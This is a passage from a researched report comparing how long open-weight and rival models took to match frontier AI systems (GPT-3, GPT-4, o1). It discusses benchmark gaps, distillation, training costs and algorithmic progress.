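| NaturalQuestions (factual questions, 64 examples) | 29.9 | 31.9 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects, five examples) | 43.9 | 46.9 |

LLaMA-13B scored higher than GPT-3 on nine of the 11 benchmarks, but usually by only two or three points. The largest gap was on BoolQ, where Zhang and colleagues had found that scores for both GPT-3 and their own models rose and fell unpredictably with model size.

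Touvron and colleagues also tested their model on the TriviaQA quiz but left GPT-3 out of that table. LLaMA-13B answered 56.6% of the questions correctly with no examples and 64.0% with 64 examples, both more than seven points below the scores that Brown and colleagues had reported for GPT-3. The two teams may have used slightly different sets of questions, but LLaMA-13B probably did worse than GPT-3 on this test. Quizzes test memorised facts, and a larger model has more room to store them.

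Some of the improvement over the formula's prediction came from design changes that other groups had published since 2020. Touvron and colleagues credit one of these, a method of tracking word order, to EleutherAI's models.

Cottier estimates that GPT-NeoX-20B took about a fifth more training compute than LLaMA-13B. If he is right, EleutherAI's volunteers had already used enough compute to match GPT-3, but they finished their model two months before DeepMind published its formula. Matching GPT-3 would also have taken compute beyond the final training run. Meta used 2,048 chips for about five months to develop the LLaMA models, which consumed an estimated 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity, about twice the figure for GPT-3's training.

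LLaMA-13B could run on a single graphics processor, whereas OPT-175B and BLOOM needed at least eight. But Meta released LLaMA-13B "to the research community", so not everyone had equal access.

### The lag under each standard

The open-match lag is shortest if a model only has to be as large as GPT-3 and longest if it has to be clearly better and available without conditions. A score on a single test can also make a small model look better than it is. Touvron and colleagues list an MMLU score of 55.1% for Flan-T5-XXL, a public Google model with only 11 billion parameters. Google had trained it further on a large set of tasks, which raises exam scores. It was not a general substitute for GPT-3, and Yang recommended it mainly as a starting point for specialised tools.

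| Standard | Model that met it | Lag after the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's size, weights on request | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months |
| GPT-3's size, anyone can download | BLOOM, July 2022 | about 25 months |
| About GPT-3's accuracy on HELM, weights on request | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months |
| About GPT-3's accuracy on HELM, anyone can download | BLOOM, July 2022 (well behind on MMLU) | about 25 months |
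| Better on its developers' tests, weights on application | GLM-130B, August 2022 | 26 months |
| Better on most tests with a far smaller model, for researchers | LLaMA-13B, February 2023 | 33 months |
| Clearly better in general, anyone can download, any use | Probably none by February 2023 | more than 33 months |

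## Were later language models matched faster?

Open-weight models took at least 23 months to match GPT-3, 14 to 16 months to match GPT-4 (March 2023), and about four months to match the preview of o1 (September 2024), OpenAI's first reasoning model. The running gap, the time since closed models reached the best open model's current score, also fell between 2022 and 2024. Since then, most estimates have put it between two and seven months, and the gap for a single open model can fall anywhere in that range depending on the test.

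### GPT-4

GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI, nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3. OpenAI kept the model's size, training data and method private, so rivals had less to copy than they did with GPT-3 in 2020.

A rival still passed GPT-4 within a year. The forum post *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks. On those tasks, Claude 3 Opus, which the American company Anthropic released in March 2024, was a significant advance on GPT-4. The first-match lag is therefore at most 12 months, and could be shorter if another closed model matched GPT-4 earlier.

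The date when an open-weight model first matched GPT-4 depends on the test. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). DeepSeek-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came out about 14 months after GPT-4 and scored 125 to GPT-4's 126. Epoch AI counted this as a match because the difference was within the margin of error. On the WeirdML benchmark, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the first to match GPT-4, in July 2024, after 16 months.

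Llama 3.1 405B took nearly twice as much training compute as GPT-4, but other developers soon needed far less. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 on Epoch's index in December 2024, well above GPT-4, with less than a sixth of GPT-4's training compute.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model such as o1 writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI explained its method only in outline. It said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and that results improved with more training and more time to think. It published test scores but kept the weights private, and it showed users a summary of the model's working instead of the full text.

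DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, with a paper on its training. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) places R1 at 130 days behind the closed models on that day. That is the time since o1-preview, so on his scale R1 had not surpassed the preview, and OpenAI had already released the full o1 in December. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that several other laboratories also produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute than o1. It estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1's ten times that, though it calls the o1 figure a speculative guess.

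R1's usefulness is disputed. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work and dates the breakthrough of open models to the summer of 2026.

Other developers could build on R1 cheaply by distillation. A team puts many questions to R1, saves the worked answers and trains a smaller existing model further on them. The smaller model learns to imitate the reasoning in those answers, so the team can skip most of the trial and error that taught R1 to reason. DeepSeek released several such models alongside R1, made from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family of open models. Epoch AI compares their scores, in per cent, on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and on graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

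| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest distilled model kept most of R1's ability on MATH but lost most of it on AIME. Distilling R1 takes about four billion tokens, little more than 1% of the text OpenAI used to train GPT-3. A small team can afford that if someone else has already paid to train both R1 and the model that learns from it.

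### How the running gap works

The running gap keeps changing after a match, as Raschka's calculation for one model shows. He uses the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. He chose it because it puts models from different years on one scale, whereas the company's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests between versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, scored 337, and its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The first publicly available closed model to reach 337 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, so the gap at release was 64 days.

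By 3 December no open model had beaten 337, so the gap was still measured from 1 September and had grown to 93 days, even though Kimi had not become any worse.

The calculation leaves out Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on that day. Nobody can know how long open models will take to reach 368 until one does.

A small difference in score can also change the gap a lot, because the best closed score rises in jumps. Amazon's open model Ergo scored 323, a level that closed models had reached on 9 June with Claude Fable 5. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 323 instead of 337, it would have been 148 days behind at release.

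### Why the estimates differ

Raschka measures most of his gaps on the day an open model's weights come out, when the gap is at its smallest. His figures for major releases run from 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 175 for Ergo, or roughly two to six months. Epoch AI instead averaged the daily gap from 1 January to 28 May 2026, including the weeks when it was growing, and got four months.

Epoch's average would have been longer without an allowance for measurement error. Epoch recalculates its index many times from random resamplings of the benchmark scores, and it counts an open model as level with an older leader if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 (August 2025) but two points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). By score alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But two points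 is well within the margin of error, so Epoch's rule could treat the two models as level and count the delay only from the day a clearly better closed model appeared.

When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average gap rose from four months to six. The six-month figure fits the scores better, because open models trailed by eight points on average. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a gain that took OpenAI more than eight months.

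Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was 3.5 months for the period since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The rise to four months is weak evidence that the gap has widened, because four lies inside that interval and the earlier estimate averaged the delay over all the score levels that open models had reached, instead of over days. The delay also varied widely. Open models took 14 months to reach GPT-4's level, but in July 2024 Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the gap stayed closed until OpenAI released o1-mini. In Raschka's index, the same Llama model was 71 days behind.

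Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared open and closed models using data from METR, a research organisation that estimates the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla found a gap of 4.4 months with data to 1 September 2026. Mozilla also calculated that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates open models would catch up in about 11 months, but a fitted trend seems too weak a basis for such an early date. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

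Gaps on cyber tasks tend to be longer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months for two Chinese models of 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months in its internal tests of open models released from January to September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3, in October 2026. Part of the difference between the 2026 figures may come from timing. AISI compared its two open models with closed ones from before April 2026, when two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. AISI warns that its figure does not predict whether open models will reproduce the jump.

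Results for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, show how much the choice of test matters. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared it with older closed models on the Intelligence Index, and Mozilla did so on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer.

| Test | Closed model with a similar result | Gap for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
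| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | about 2 months |
| Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated attack on a company network | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |

The Terminal-Bench figure is a minimum, since an earlier closed model may have scored the same. The longest gap comes from the longest task, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the results from its short tasks because it has fewer simulations of long attacks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the cyber skill for a step or because it lost track of a long plan.

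The gap can disappear on a single test. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known vulnerabilities, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch's gap of six to seven months for the same model is based on an index of cyber tests.

### Objections to the running gap

Cloutier and colleagues think that no single set of tests can compare models over several years. People design a benchmark to tell the models of its time apart, and it stops being informative once nearly every new model does well on it. A newer benchmark can also be too hard to rank older models. yaroslavvb notes that models from 2023 score so low on the current Intelligence Index that their order is mostly noise. Cloutier and colleagues therefore split the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning,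 and "agentic" models that carry out long tasks with tools) and ran separate tests for each. They found that in each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to catch up with the era's first closed model.

Two halvings across three eras are too few to establish a trend. The result also depends on which models start and end each era, which Cloutier and colleagues admit is a subjective choice. For the first era, they compare Llama 2 70B with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had already surpassed with GPT-4. Still, they are right that changing the tests can mislead. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index and Claude Fable 5 scored 60. By mid-September the index used a new set of tests, and Kimi K3 scored 44 while the new leader, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 53. The gap looks three times as wide, but both the leader and the tests had changed.

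Another objection is that all these estimates compare released models, while the leading companies have better ones in private. Raschka and Epoch both accept this, and Epoch adds that its index leaves out any model with too few public test results. But followers also hold models back, as DeepMind did when it kept Gopher, its answer to GPT-3, private for a year. The release date is still the right one for measuring what outsiders can use.

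Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch says that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores, so its four-month estimate may be too short. Developers can also choose tests that favour their models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Tuning is unlikely to fully explain the short gap, because AISI found a gap of four to seven months on tasks from its own test suite. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, was less impressed by GLM-5.2, judging it probably the strongest open model on cyber tasks when it came out but still significantly behind the best closed American models.

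The unit of measurement can decide whether the gap seems to widen or narrow. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a developer whose training compute grows quickly with one whose compute grows slowly. They prove that if the score has a ceiling, such as 100% correct, the difference must eventually shrink to nothing, because both developers approach the same ceiling. If the score has no ceiling, the difference can last for ever. The same skill can produce both results when it is scored in different ways. If a closed model answers 99.9% of questions correctly and an open one 99%, they are less than a point apart, but the open model makes ten times as many mistakes.

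Fogelson and colleagues derive an approximate rule for small error rates:

log(1/ε) ≈ α log C − log(AT).

Here ε is the error rate, C the training compute, T the number of tokens in an answer, and A and α are constants. They find that, under the scaling formula DeepMind fitted in its Chinchilla work, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much compute, which makes α about 0.15. A developer with ten times as much compute as its rival would then make about 30% fewer errors. The ratio of their error rates stays the same as both developers improve, though the difference in percentage points shrinks.

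Task length has no ceiling, and if it keeps doubling, a constant lag in months means a growing gap in hours. With Mozilla's figures of a 4.4-month lag and a doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, an open model manages tasks about 57% as long as the closed leader's. The open model is 26 minutes behind when the leader reaches one hour, and more than four hours behind when the leader reaches ten hours.

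An average also doesn't show what each model is good at. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) analysed head-to-head votes by users of the website LM Arena and data on which models people use. The leading models had moved closer together, and developers improved most in the categories where they trailed, but each kept its own strengths. Kimi K3 went straight to first place on Arena's coding leaderboard in July 2026, as NDTV reported, although it ranked behind the best American models on broader measures.

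Finally, many people who can download an open model cannot run it. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, and says most people who have such a model cannot run it. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. According to Epoch, models that fit on a consumer graphics card reach the level of the best closed models within a year.

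Most users get around this by paying a hosting company to run the model. Cloutier and colleagues say that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. These customers pay lower prices, but like customers of closed models, they depend on someone else's chips.

### How much distillation explains

Open developers stay within months of the leaders while using far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch. Some people attribute the short gap to distillation from the leaders' models.

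Epoch's essay finds that distillation could make a follower's compute go several times further, though it describes the evidence as patchy. Qwen models trained on R1's outputs needed several times less compute than ordinary models to reach the same GPQA score, and at least hundreds of times less to reach the same MATH score. Savings that differ so much between two tests are weak evidence about general ability, so the essay also covers models with broader results. Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so the saving from distillation alone was probably smaller.

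American companies have accused rivals of distilling their models in bulk. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax trained on Claude's outputs, and Epoch thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as it takes to distil R1. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google has complained that one actor prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times. Even at 10,000 tokens per answer, 100,000 prompts would produce only one billion tokens.

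The most serious claim is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data it extracted from Claude Fable 5. The NSA, CISA and the FBI made this allegation in a joint advisory, but Mozilla calls it "asserted, and unshown". Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only five weeks later, on 16 July. Epoch assumes that a large training run takes about three months, so answers from Fable 5 could have influenced only the last stages of training. Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models for longer.

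The AI newsletter Interconnects argues that distillation from closed American models played at most a relatively small part in Kimi K3. It attributes the model's strength to better data, algorithms, tools and training environments, and to using known methods on a larger scale.

Unnamed industry sources offered another explanation in AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*. They said Chinese developers keep up because DeepSeek releases a strong base model, which the others then train further. This cannot easily explain Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's largest model.

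Distillation has limits. A much smaller model cannot absorb everything its teacher knows, as the scores of the distilled R1 models show, and distilled models may do well on the tests their makers had in mind but worse elsewhere. Epoch also expects that developers still need their own reinforcement learning to build a model that reasons well in many settings. Leading companies could block distillation by keeping their best models to themselves or to chosen customers. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can make up for a several-fold disadvantage in compute but not a ten-fold one.

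### Whether the lags have shortened

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| First match by any group, by public release | GPT-3: 14 to 15 months | GPT-4: at most 12 months; o1-preview: about 4 months |
| Open match | GPT-3: 23 to more than 33 months | GPT-4: 14 to 16 months; o1-preview: about 4 months |
| Gap at release, Raschka | 71 days (July 2024), 130 days (January 2025) | 95 days (Kimi K3), 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
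| Average gap on Epoch's index | 3.5 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| Gap on cyber tasks, AISI | 6 to 10 months (2025) | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) |

The open-match lag fell with each of these breakthroughs. The trend in the first-match lag is less clear, since DeepMind finished Gopher only seven months after the GPT-3 paper and nobody outside the companies knows when a rival first had a model as good as GPT-4. The open-match lag may have fallen from GPT-4 to o1 more because o1 was easier to match than because followers had become faster. DeepSeek could add reasoning to a model it already had, whereas matching GPT-4 meant training a much larger model from scratch.

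The running gap shrank before the period that most of the estimates cover. When Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers in May 2022, it was about level with a closed model that was 23 months old, which is the gap by Raschka's method. Major open releases since mid-2024 have been about two to six months behind. Raschka's figures show no steady decline within that range, and Epoch's average has not fallen.

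Only the cyber tests show the gap clearly narrowing since 2025, and AISI made that comparison before any open model had reproduced the jump of April 2026. If AI is improving faster, a four-month lag in 2026 may also leave a follower further behind in ability than the same lag did in 2024.

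## What held the followers back?

To match an AI breakthrough, a group has to decide to try, get the computing power, work out what the leader left unpublished, and then train and test its own system. Ben Cottier's case studies of GPT-3 and similar models suggest that the big AI laboratories were slow to decide, while smaller groups mainly lacked chips. Working out the unpublished details typically took followers weeks or a few months.

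### Where the months went

Outsiders seldom know when a company decided to start a project or when its chips arrived, but published dates show roughly how long five projects took to start, to build and train a system, and to release it. The table measures these times from the GPT-3 paper for the language models, the AlphaGo paper for Fine Art, and DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo Zero for ELF OpenGo.

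| Project | Before work began | Building and training | From finished system to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind) | None, since work began before the GPT-3 paper | 7 months | 12 months |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | About 16 months | 2½ months | 4 months |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI), which fell short of GPT-3 | About 6 months | About 14 months | A few weeks |
| Fine Art (Tencent) | Almost none | 12½ months | None, since it played in public |
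| ELF OpenGo (Facebook) | About 2½ months | About 4 months | Included in the 4 months |

Most of Meta's delay came in the 16 months before its OPT-175B logbook begins. The logbook covers 78 days, including 33 for the final training run, which ended in January 2022. A lack of suitable chips probably didn't cause the delay, because Nvidia released its first A100s in May 2020, two weeks before the GPT-3 paper came out. But Meta may have been waiting for its own cluster, and nobody outside the company knows how much of the 16 months that took.

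EleutherAI's volunteers opened the code repository for GPT-NeoX in December 2020 and then took more than a year to build and train the model. Most of them worked on it far less than full-time, so they did much less work in that time than they would have at a company. Tencent's engineers spent almost their whole delay building, training and testing.

### What GPT-3 and OPT-175B cost

In his study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimated how much OpenAI spent on GPT-3 and how much Meta spent replicating it two years later. His 90% confidence intervals are in brackets.

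| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trial and error | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

To estimate the totals, Cottier assumed that a project uses three times as much compute as its final run, with a range of two to five. He based this on intuition and on a comment from one researcher at an industry lab that a tenfold ratio would not be shocking for a team learning from scratch. The totals in the table are more than three times the final runs, probably because he multiplied ranges with long upper tails rather than single values. BLOOM gives his assumption some independent support, since its final run used about 37% of the project's electricity, so the whole project used about 2.7 times as much as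 the run.

Cottier counted the members of each core team from the contributions listed in its paper. He included people who built the model or ran the standard tests and left out those who studied the model's social effects.

Other costs looked small next to compute. He estimated that labour for an average project of this kind cost $1.7 million ($380,000 to $3.9 million), so compute cost about 16 times as much. Collecting GPT-3's raw training text would have cost about $660,000 ($270,000 to $1.3 million), or 1/31 of the compute cost.

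The cost of the final training run fell sevenfold, although both models needed about the same amount of arithmetic. OpenAI's V100 chips could do at most 125 trillion operations a second, and Meta's A100s could do 312 trillion. OpenAI reportedly reached 21% of its chips' peak speed and Meta 47%, so each of Meta's chips did about 5.6 times as much useful work. The two chips cost about the same to rent on Google's cloud in 2022, so faster chips and better use of them explain most of the fall, though Cottier suspects that developers measure utilisation in different ways.

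*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) attributes a larger share of development cost to labour than the earlier estimate did. It counts only the value that chips lose while a project is using them, which under its assumptions is about 28% a year. That puts the hardware cost of developing GPT-3 at about $4 million, a twelfth of the earlier figure for total compute. Staff account for 29% to 49% of the development cost of four models, including GPT-3 and OPT-175B, or 19% to 33% if company shares don't count as pay.

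The two studies disagree partly because the earlier one started from cloud rental prices and counted only salaries. The later one used a typical pay package of $330,000 a year, which may be wrong for a young company such as OpenAI. Cottier and colleagues could check their estimates for Meta's final run against the logbook, which gives 793.5 hours at about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. They had estimated $1.5 million from rental prices and only $700,000 from the hardware's loss of value. The earlier study's estimate of $1.7 million is closer to Meta's figure.

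A project can look inexpensive if its cost includes only the value the chips lose during use, but that helps only a company that already owns a cluster and will use it again. At the 2024 paper's chip prices, and with its allowances for servers and networking, buying 992 A100s would have cost about $25 million to $30 million. A group that could not rent or borrow that many chips needed the whole sum up front, even for a two-month project.

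### Compute and expertise

Cottier ranked access to compute as the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, and machine-learning expertise second. He thought data and ideas mattered less, because the data cost little by comparison and developers published most of the ideas.

EleutherAI is the best evidence that compute was the main obstacle. Sid Black, the main developer of its model, told Cottier that the group could probably have replicated GPT-3 if its sponsor, the cloud company CoreWeave, had offered more chips. After reading a draft in which Cottier doubted this, Black put the chance at about 40% to 50%. Some members also preferred not to build a larger model, so more chips might not have been enough.

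A reader of Cottier's study asked why much smaller groups had so soon got results like those of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. Cottier answered that Stable Diffusion, one of the rival systems, took about 5 × 10²² FLOP to train, a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Its developers also used newer chips, which he thought could be six times more efficient, so training it might have cost a thirty-sixth as much as GPT-3. Another reader added that GPT-3 had a simpler design but was harder to engineer because it had to be split across more chips. The comparison therefore supports both halves of Cottier's ranking.

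Cottier estimated that a core team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of parameters. About 40% of its members would have to be engineers who could make training run efficiently across many chips. EleutherAI's team had gained this experience by training smaller models. Stella Biderman, one of its leaders, told him that they were not "figuring out how to do things from scratch".

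Labour costs may understate the problem, because money cannot quickly produce engineers with rare experience. Cottier guessed that ten engineers on $150,000 a year would cost $750,000 for a six-month project. If they insisted on contracts of one or two years, the cost would be $1.5 million to $3 million, about as much as Meta's final training run.

Expertise and money can partly replace each other. Cottier expressed the trade-off as

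budget = K × Q × P × D ÷ U.

Q is the compute of the final run, and P is the rental price of one operation on a chip running at full speed. K is the project's total compute divided by the compute of the final run, and U is the share of the chips' peak speed that the team achieves. D is the fraction of the rental price that the group pays, which Cottier set at 0.3 for a group with its own cluster. For GPT-3's compute on A100s, Q × P came to about $820,000 in 2022.

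An expert laboratory might have K = 2, U = 0.5 and D = 0.3, and would need about $1 million. A less experienced team that rents its chips might have K = 5, U = 0.3 and D = 0.63, and would need about $8.6 million. Allowing for uncertainty, Cottier concluded that only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 in 2022 with about $2 million of compute ($0.5–5 million). With about $10 million ($3–30 million), four people with two years of combined experience could have replicated it.

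He was 70% confident in these conclusions, allowing for a factor-of-two error in the budgets and the required skill. In his own data, however, EleutherAI's small team achieved 38% of peak speed, nearly twice the figure reported for OpenAI. This is a weakness in his analysis, because it means U clearly depends on chips and software as well as skill.

### Waiting for the price to fall

A group that can't afford a match today can wait until it becomes cheaper. Suppose that a match costs C now and that the cost halves every h months. After t months it will be

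cost = C × 2^(−t/h).

A group with a budget of B can afford the match when the cost has fallen to B, so its waiting time is

t = h × log₂(C/B).

The logarithm gives the number of halvings needed. A group with a quarter of the money needs two, and a group with a sixteenth needs four.

Based on Cottier's figures for the final runs, h, the time it takes the cost to halve, was about eight months. The cost fell from $12 million to $1.7 million, or 2.8 halvings, in the 23 months between the GPT-3 and OPT-175B papers. At that rate, a group with $200,000 would have needed 5.9 halvings and waited about four years, until May 2024.

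This result is very rough because it depends on two uncertain costs. Using opposite ends of Cottier's intervals gives a halving time of five to 20 months and a wait of about three to eight years. The $200,000 also covers only the final run. If it must cover all the trial and error as well, applying the same method to the total costs of $49 million and $6 million gives a wait of five years.

The cost fell between the two runs entirely because computing got cheaper, and computing could not keep getting cheaper that quickly. Cottier and colleagues use a trend in which the price of a given amount of computing falls by only about 28% a year, or by half every 26 months. For costs to keep halving every eight months, developers also had to get the same performance from less computing.

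In December 2022, Cottier calculated the cost of producing a model as good as GPT-3 using DeepMind's new formula for balancing model size against training text. His estimate was $290,000 for a group with its own chips ($120,000 to $780,000) and $960,000 for one that rented them without a discount ($380,000 to $2.6 million). The waiting-time formula predicts about $860,000 for that month, which is close to the rental estimate but three times the estimate for owners.

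LLaMA-13B, the small model that Meta released in February 2023, also came in below the predicted cost. At OPT-175B's cost per operation, its final run would have cost about $420,000. The waiting-time formula gives $730,000 for that month and does not fall to $420,000 until about six months later. The comparison is loose because LLaMA-13B did not beat GPT-3 on every test.

GPT-4 is a more recent test case. DeepSeek-V3 surpassed it 21 months later with less than a sixth of the training compute. This implies the compute needed for GPT-4's performance halved at least every eight months. Any fall in chip prices would have reduced the cost further.

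### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Economists of AI call this kind of saving algorithmic progress, which includes better network designs, training methods and data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post heavily revised in February 2026, compares estimated halving times of eight months from Epoch AI, six months from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and seven and a half months from a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues.

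*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improved slightly faster than earlier work had found, though the results are broadly consistent. The researchers developed a statistical method that places models and tests on one scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. Google DeepMind paid for the research.

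MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a much faster rate. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The post combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with test scores from Artificial Analysis. It picks out each model that reached some level of ability with less compute than any earlier model at that level, then fits a line through those models. From 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

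The estimates lead to very different waits for a group that has a sixtieth of the money it needs.

| Source of the rate | Halving time | Wait for a 60-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and OPT-175B training costs | 8 months | 4 years |
| Epoch AI | 8 months | 4 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 7½ months | 3 years 8 months |
| Amodei | 6 months | 3 years |
| MIRI, lower figure | 3 months | 1½ years |
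| MIRI, higher figure | 2 months | 1 year |

Only the first row measures cost in dollars. The others measure compute, so cheaper chips would shorten those waits a little.

Epoch AI's threefold yearly saving comes from models of 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's figure also includes the later stages, in which developers train the model to answer questions well, and it measures the saving for a follower reaching a level that another developer has already reached. That makes it more relevant to followers, though part of the saving may come from distillation.

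MIRI's figure may overstate how quickly followers catch up because of how models are tested. In the forum discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one commenter argued that developers of recent models tune them more closely to well-known benchmarks and that more test questions leak into the training text over time. Both effects would make recent models look better than they are. The commenter agreed that threefold a year is too low for followers, because it leaves out distillation and the later stages of training.

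The DeepSeek-V3 comparison fits the slower estimates. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 had halved every three months, it would have fallen to less than a hundredth of GPT-4's compute after 21 months, but DeepSeek used about a sixth. This does not refute MIRI's figure, because DeepSeek built a clearly better model than GPT-4 and was not trying to match it with as little compute as possible.

The halving time is also only an average. The cost of matching GPT-3 fell in jumps when Nvidia released the A100 and when DeepMind published its formula in March 2022. In Go, the program KataGo needed about a fiftieth of the computation that ELF OpenGo used. A group whose budget is just below the current cost may wait for months and then have far more than it needs.

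### Publicity, donated chips and open tools

Cottier also ranked the factors that sped followers up, putting publicity about GPT-3's abilities first, donated compute second and open software for training large models third. The ranking is his judgement, because he measured none of the three directly.

Donated compute made the projects outside the big companies possible. Google let EleutherAI use its chips for free through a research programme, but not enough to train a model the size of GPT-3. CoreWeave then lent the group Nvidia chips because it was setting up its cloud business and wanted to test its hardware and learn what people who train large models need. French state agencies provided compute worth an estimated $3.4 million for BLOOM. Cottier thought sponsorship matters less for who leads the field, since the leading companies can pay for their own chips.

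The open software solved a memory problem. Storing GPT-3's 175 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 350 gigabytes, and one of OpenAI's V100 chips held at most 32. A developer therefore has to split the model across many chips and keep them all busy while they exchange results. In September 2019 Nvidia published Megatron-LM, a program for doing this. It can divide the arithmetic of a single layer among several chips, assign different layers to different chips, and have separate groups of chips process different text. In April 2021 researchers showed how to combine the three methods on thousands of chips.

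The developers of OPT-175B, Jurassic-1-Jumbo, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM all used code from Megatron-LM. Black found it and a similar Microsoft tool, DeepSpeed, frustrating and time-consuming to adapt, but he called Megatron-LM "really fast" and was glad to have it. Nvidia had a commercial reason to publish Megatron-LM, because it helps people train models on Nvidia's chips.

A graduate student who had replicated GPT-2, a much smaller model than GPT-3, told the researcher Toby Shevlane that a high-school student could do the same with Megatron's code and enough money. Cottier thinks something similar became true of GPT-3 after Megatron's 2021 update. This seems too strong, since Meta's engineers used the code and still struggled to keep their training run going.

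### What OpenAI's secrecy cost

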